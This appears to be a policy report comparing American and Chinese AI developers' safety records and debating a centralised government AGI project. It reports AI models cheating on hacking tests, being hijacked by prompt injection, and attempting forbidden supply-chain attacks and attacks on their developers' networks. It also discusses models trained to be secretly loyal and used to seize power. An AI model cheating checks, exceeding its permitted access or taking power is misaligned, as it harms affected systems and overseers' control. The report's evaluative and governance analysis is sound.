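American companies made both the best and the worst models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but so did one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so one model's result may not be typical of its developer.

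The figures are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although Faisal notes that it pays for its public tests itself.

The ranking is different in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests. Across 15 attacks, testers hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). They hijacked the best Gemini 4 models about 2% of the time. Google made the model that cheated most, but also some of the models most resistant to hijacking.

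British government tests produced a different ranking again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. Axios reported rates of 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the detection software can miss some cheating.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least in Gray Swan's test two months later. OpenAI may have improved the model, or the two tests may measure different faults.

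Chinese models have similar problems. The security company Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 cheated to reach correct answers and violated instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

### How much can nationality explain?

In the AI Safety Index, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, which both work under American law, is larger, at two points. Nationality statistically accounts for about 43% of the variation among the eight companies' scores, but that share includes the effects of other differences between the two groups, such as their access to chips. Eight companies are also too few for a precise estimate.

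The Chinese scores are much closer together, so a common cause may be keeping them low. That cause could equally be the political system or the companies' shared habit of publishing little. Mistral scored lowest of all despite being based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of the three jurisdictions, and this is a reason for caution in attributing the scores to national rules.

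Companies' scores also change while their country's basic system stays the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. xAI's grade fell in the months after California's SB 53 took effect.

### What else differs between the two groups?

Distance from the frontier is a plausible cause of the differences between American and Chinese developers. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as a Claude model released four months earlier. A company that trails by several months may assume that any serious danger would already have appeared in its rivals' models.

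Chinese companies took more precautions as their models improved. In October 2026 Moonshot reduced the hacking material in its training data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks unusually frank for a product launch, though outsiders couldn't check it until the weights came out. MiniMax's restrictions and DeepSeek's release policy followed within about six weeks.

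The capability gap between Z.ai and the leading American companies doesn't explain why Z.ai published so little about GLM-5.2. The American companies were already publishing their risk assessments in December 2025, when their models were roughly as capable as GLM-5.2 was in June.

A shortage of computing power could limit how much testing Chinese companies do. However, xAI received only a D- for risk assessment despite having some of the industry's largest data centres. The shortage also results largely from American export controls, so any harm it does to safety would be weak evidence about the effects of Chinese state direction.

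A company needs some money to employ a safety team, but beyond that, wealth doesn't seem to predict the grades. Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, which OpenAI earned in about a day and a half in the second quarter of 2026. But Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai and has almost the same score. Google and Meta are richer than Anthropic and scored lower.

Tests of the models best support the open-weight business model as an explanation for the differences. A company that publishes its models' weights gives up most of its control over misuse, and Nvidia's poor results suggest that this disadvantage applies to American developers too.

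Meta's change in licensing allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Meta had favoured open releases, but Awesome Agents' *Benchmarks broken, AI finds zero-days at scale* reports that it chose a closed licence for the first flagship models from its new laboratory. Its safety grade rose slightly over roughly the same period. But Meta also published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests, and it could have done both while keeping its weights open.

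Open weights can't explain missing safety documents, since a company can publish a model and its safety tests together. The open-weight business model also isn't fully separate from the national system. The Chinese government has reasons to favour open models, and a Chinese company may publish weights to win foreign customers who distrust its online service.

Disclosure rules probably account for some of the difference in published evidence. Chinese companies send test results and filings to regulators, while California makes large developers publish theirs. A Chinese company could therefore tell its government more than an American company tells its own and still look more secretive. Disclosure rules can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before any American law required one.

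The problem extends beyond China. AI News, summarising Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that most frontier models have no published results on common benchmarks for fairness, security and human agency. The companies often test these areas internally but rarely use measures that outsiders can compare.

Company age may explain some of the differences in score, but not all of them. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023, and a young company may release its first models before it has built a safety team or settled how staff should raise concerns. But Anthropic, founded in 2021, is two years younger than Z.ai and has the highest score. Google and Alibaba are both long established, and their scores are far apart.

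Founders' beliefs match some companies' approach to safety, but not all. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI, and DeepSeek's Liang told investors that he cared only about making models more intelligent. But Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could be catastrophic, and his company still failed on safety. A founder's beliefs affect a release only if the founder acts on them despite competition, and in China a founder who publicly favoured slowing down would be contradicting the foreign ministry.

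No single explanation fits all the evidence. Open weights explain much of the difference in how well models resist misuse, while disclosure rules and company habits better explain the difference in publication. Founders' beliefs may help explain the wide differences among American companies. The Chinese system most clearly affects what Chinese companies choose to test, because its rules reward attention to forbidden content.

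### Chinese companies are poor examples of state direction

Even a reliable comparison between American and Chinese developers would not settle whether state-directed development is more careful, because Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek run their own laboratories and compete on price, though within limits set by the Chinese government.

The index therefore compares two competitive industries under different governments. It covers neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which are closer to state-directed development.

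American companies are also subject to some state direction, as Anthropic's disputes with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon showed. To find out whether state direction consistently affects how careful developers are, researchers would need to compare developers under more and less of it within each country.

### What would separate the causes?

Researchers could learn more by comparing developers whose circumstances change with similar developers whose circumstances do not. Each of the following observations would favour one explanation over the others.

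| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A developer changes its safety practices after the state gains a board seat, while similar developers don't | State ownership matters |
| Chinese and American companies disclose equally once the EU enforces the same duty on both | Disclosure rules caused much of the publication gap |
| An American company falls well behind its rivals and starts to test less | Distance from the frontier matters |
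| Chinese companies get more chips and use some of them for safety tests | The chip shortage was limiting their testing |
| A company's models resist attacks better after it stops publishing weights | The open-weight business model matters |
| A company keeps its safety practices after its founder leaves | Its care depends on more than the founder's beliefs |

DeepSeek published its release policy within months of selling shares to state investors, but the state's investment is unlikely to be the main reason. The shares carry almost no votes, and Moonshot and MiniMax also took new precautions that autumn. A better test would compare a developer in which officials gained real authority with a similar one in which they did not, much as Hausman compared nuclear reactors that changed owners with those that didn't. Researchers would have to record both companies' practices beforehand, such as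 how long each takes to publish safety results after a release.

The EU's rules may allow an earlier test, because they put the same duties on Chinese and American companies that offer powerful models in Europe. If Chinese companies then disclosed as much as American ones, their earlier silence would look more like a response to Chinese rules than a lack of care. If they disclosed less, researchers would have to look at company habits or at how strictly the Commission enforced the duty. The comparison is limited because companies can stay out of Europe, and those that do operate there send much of the required information to the Commission privately.

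Testers could improve one comparison now by taking Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability, removing the online filters from both and giving them the same tests. This would rule out the filters and the choice to publish weights as causes of any remaining difference, though the companies' money, training data or priorities could still explain it.

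## Would a single government project be more careful?

Some people who doubt that racing companies can build advanced AI safely want the US government to combine the companies' work in one national project. This would end the contest between American developers and might protect their models better from theft. It would also concentrate power, make mistakes easier to hide and give China a reason to build a rival project. No such project exists, so supporters and critics argue mainly from incentives and the history of other technologies.

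### The case for one project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a national "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted to beat China, and its wording gives no reason to expect a careful project.

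Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case earlier that year in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government would probably form a joint venture with the companies rather than seize them, and would treat them much as the Pentagon treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

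Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify the project. If foreign spies can copy a model's weights, the developer's caution matters little, because the thieves decide how to use the copy. He doubts that a private company could keep out a determined state, since doing so requires invasive vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal groups and disloyal staff, and only the top two protect against states.

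A merged project would also have no American rival to overtake it. Aschenbrenner wants it to be able to "spend some of our lead", for example by delaying a training run for three months when safety test results look doubtful. Separate companies would have to agree on such a delay, and antitrust law makes that kind of agreement risky. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set a single list of dangers that require a pause, without the risk that the least careful developer would gain from everyone else's restraint.

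Somebody needs the authority to order that delay, and Aschenbrenner doesn't want it to be a chief executive. He trusts courts, Congress and soldiers' duty to refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained American governments. He writes that AI companies' own arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably meaning the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

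A publicly funded project wouldn't need revenue. Shareholders, competitors and shrinking cash reserves push companies to release models quickly, as Belfield points out, while a project funded by Congress could leave a finished model unused. But it would have to keep persuading Congress to fund it, which can also create production pressure, as it did at NASA.

Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent. He mainly claims that one will happen and that companies acting alone would be worse.

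### Would one project race less?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examines these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It agrees that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them.

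A merger would also end any competition to be safer. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products when customers can tell the difference. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 are a small example.

A single project's effect on racing with China depends on the size of the American lead. One project could pool the companies' computing power and move faster at first, and a larger lead could then allow a slower finish. Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable in that late stage, between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them. Suppose separate American companies would be six months ahead of China and a single project would be twelve months ahead. The project could stop for six months to study a dangerous model and still have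 the same lead as the companies.

Forethought gives several reasons why this might not happen:

- China might merge its own developers, which would keep the gap at six months, or shrink it if Beijing centralised more efficiently.
- A government project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas.
- China might try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.
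- The project might have a long lead and refuse to use it. If Congress had paid for it in order to beat China, its leaders would find a pause hard to defend.

Better management could reduce the bureaucracy but couldn't easily remove the political pressure, which would come from the project's purpose. That pressure seriously weakens the argument for a slower finish, which works only if the leaders are willing to give up some of the lead they were appointed to win.

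The Chinese government currently has good reason to leave its AI companies in private hands, but an American national project might change its mind. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) warns that the United States could lose the resulting race. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres and power stations, and China is good at building on that scale. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

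### Secrecy and concentrated power

Fewer people would be able to recognise a single project's mistakes and free to report them. When several companies develop frontier AI, each employs experts who can spot a rival's reckless test and who gain from exposing it. Hugging Face, for example, was free to announce the July 2026 attack on its systems. If a secret government project had caused that attack, officials might have classified the evidence, as the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its estimates of the damage a reactor accident could cause.

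Secrecy can mislead the people in charge as well. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that false estimates of German progress had made the work less cautious. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. It also continued after Germany surrendered, although it had been started out of fear of a German bomb. Belfield blames later American alarms over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union on secrecy, which left few people able to question the facts. A classified AI project would depend on similar intelligence about China.

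Chessen and Martell think a secret, military project would also cause the public to lose trust in AI. They propose a civilian programme modelled on Apollo, which took about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project, around 0.4% a year, but worked in public. More openness would help outsiders notice mistakes, but it wouldn't remove production pressure. Apollo was itself a race with a deadline, and three of its astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967.

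Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would control the West's most advanced AI and work closely with the president. Freedom from commercial pressure might make it more careful, but it also wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, which could leave everyone else with much weaker AI. A small group inside the project could train models to be secretly loyal to that group, and few outsiders would have the skill to detect it. At worst, the group could use the models to seize power permanently.

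Congress could limit what the project may do and let companies sell services based on its models. Forethought doubts that such limits would last. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, but a government with the only project could drop its own rules with few consequences.

Aschenbrenner fears the opposite, that a chief executive with superintelligent AI could overthrow the government. He would require the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, since Vice-President Truman and almost all of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. The two sides differ mainly over whether courts and Congress could still restrain a government that alone held the most capable AI. Those institutions have a long record, but during that time anyone who wanted to misuse the state's power needed many people to cooperate. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials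 would weaken that protection, whoever controlled the AI.

It is also less clear than Aschenbrenner suggests that a single project would be more secure. Forethought accepts that one project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and more aggressively. It might therefore keep models away from criminals and small states but not from China, which has the skill and motive to steal them. The government could also provide or require strong security at separate companies.

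Tight security could damage safety culture too. Belfield notes that staff at secure government sites may have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and get approval to travel abroad. He expects such conditions to make it much harder for a project to hire and keep researchers. Those who stayed would also find it harder to raise safety concerns with anyone outside the project.

Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising development would be good. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power.

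### What a careful government project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance to find out how such a project could be less dangerous. She announces four priorities but sets out only three:

- The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control AI that is more capable than people.
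- It should stay able to give up the race if the evidence shows that nobody can build such AI safely.
- It should plan from the beginning for what happens after it succeeds, including how to avoid provoking other countries into an attack.

She then describes seven safety features. The last column of the table, which is not from her paper, covers whether a private company could adopt each one.

| Safety feature | What the project would do | Could a company do it? |
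|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangers upwards | Require reports at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power and when dangerous abilities appear; protect staff who object | Yes |
| Pause rules | Let technical staff trigger a halt, and require evidence of safety before work resumes | Yes |
| A board with binding authority | Need the approval of civilian technical experts for major steps | Partly; without a law, a company could take the power back |
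| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Yes |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Track foreign projects and prepare for theft, military threats or a coup | Only in part |
| Verification research | Develop ways to check that countries obey an agreement to limit AI | It could help with the technology |
| A plan for automated research | Limit how much authority AI systems get and how far they speed up development | Yes |

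The rules for pausing training show how much detail such a project would need. A junior engineer who saw an imminent danger would tell a designated senior colleague, who would stop the training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't talk them out of stopping. The engineer might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the board would hear about it within several more hours. Only the board could make the final decision to resume training.

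To resume, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the danger is acceptably low. The board would also require one before training began, after the first main stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to new systems. Each step would need more than a simple majority.

Companies already do some of this. OpenAI has its own rules for stopping work after an alarm, and Anthropic waits before letting a new model help improve later ones.

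The board is harder for a company to copy because it would get its power from Congress. During the Manhattan Project, a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they had no vote and their advice wasn't binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to be full members of the board. She would also give it more power than the advisory board that reviews the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites.

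None of this requires the government to own the developer. Congress could give an independent board a veto over private training runs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses private reactors. Intelligence agencies can follow China's progress no matter who builds America's models. A single project would have one set of limits and no domestic rival to undercut them, but a law binding every American developer could achieve much the same.

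Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would probably delay AGI. In 2025, she thought nobody could yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. A project that followed her rules would have to stop until the science improved, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's call to race.

### Sharing control with companies and allies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write *Racing to the Precipice*, wants to keep AGI in companies and spread their ownership around the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting foreigners and foreign governments, including rivals such as China, buy shares. The US government would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development. It would also promise not to seize the companies, which could still refuse to build or sell something they thought harmful.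 Bostrom calls these powers of the government and the companies "a kind of dual veto".

Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders would have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. He concedes that shares wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects. He argues that his plan would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. However, people without savings would gain little direct influence from the right to buy shares.

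In 2026, the government and Anthropic each used their veto. The government's veto worked when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models. Anthropic also managed to refuse the Pentagon's demands, but officials retaliated against it. A company's veto is weak if only a very rich or stubborn company can risk using it. Neither veto improves safety when the company and the government both want to go faster.

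Belfield prefers a partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States. Its members could include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Canada. They would begin with a pilot project and, if it went well, gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects. He ranks the three options from first (best) to third:

| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
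|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and he says researchers in the field disagree about them. His best argument is that a president would struggle to secretly plan a surprise attack with AI, because several governments and companies would have to go along with it. Foreign rivals might then feel less need to race. Allies would also have some leverage, since Dutch and Taiwanese companies dominate parts of the chip supply chain.

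But Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave but not outvote it. An ally that doubted a model's safety would therefore have to either complain, which Washington could ignore, or break with its most powerful partner. The F-35 fighter programme, which he uses as a template, also became notorious for delays and rising costs.

### Would governments slow down?

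A board or a veto can stop a dangerous project only if somebody with power is willing to use it. Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal tested that willingness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. AI's rapid progress since the summer was part of what convinced him.

He wanted the slowdown to be worldwide and said this would require China's cooperation. But he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, and he continued to support export controls on advanced chips, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In effect, he was asking China to slow down and remain behind.

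China's government had little reason to accept those terms, and its foreign ministry dismissed the idea. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Gabriel Wagner, who studies Chinese AI policy, thought the two sides agreed more about the dangers than people assumed. China's updated safety framework, for instance, covers self-improving AI.

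The US government was no keener to slow down. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in the days after Amodei's essay. When he met Xi Jinping later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both governments therefore objected to slowing down because they wanted a national advantage. If either had owned its country's leading developers, it would have had the authority to pause them, but at least that month it would not have wanted to.

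Central authority might still help in an emergency. Su argued that China's control over infrastructure and business could let it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that neither government seemed ready for a real loss of control.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for American legislation that Amodei has since set out in his November essay. They include a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves. Congress could pass such a law without China's consent, but it would have to accept the risk that China wouldn't follow.

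### What the United States and China agreed instead

The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents. They held their first AI dialogue that September during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The officials in charge were mainly responsible for the economy. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks produced a proposal for a system to notify the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security.

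Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas during Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. Their governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promise a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nevertheless describes the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement". Both accounts can be correct if "formal" means a signed document with detailed obligations.

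Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American cyberattack. A quick explanation through the channel could have corrected that mistake, provided that they believed it. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

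On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi were then due to meet in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. But the day before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

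Without a clear threshold, each government can decide what to report. MiniMax's M4 model attacked the company's own network during testing, but a Chinese official might see no reason to tell Washington about an accident that harmed no outsiders. Reporting it would also reveal how capable the model was. Officials can also pass on only what a company has admitted, and California's usual deadline for such reports is so long that a warning could reach Beijing far too late.

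Careful planning can make official warnings much faster. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a system that American agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the system worked within a single government, whose members had no reason to hide their findings from the president.

Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits how fast anyone develops AI. An incident report also reveals little about how close a country is to its next model, and a rival would need to know that before it could safely slow down. Any agreement to slow down would have to let each side check whether the other was complying. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they would find no physical trace in a data centre of whether its computers had done permitted or forbidden work.

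Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building controls into AI chips and cites an estimate that researchers could produce a convincing prototype in about 18 months. She also points to 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union, while still rivals, jointly tested ways of measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions. The United States and China could begin similar work on AI before either is ready to slow down.
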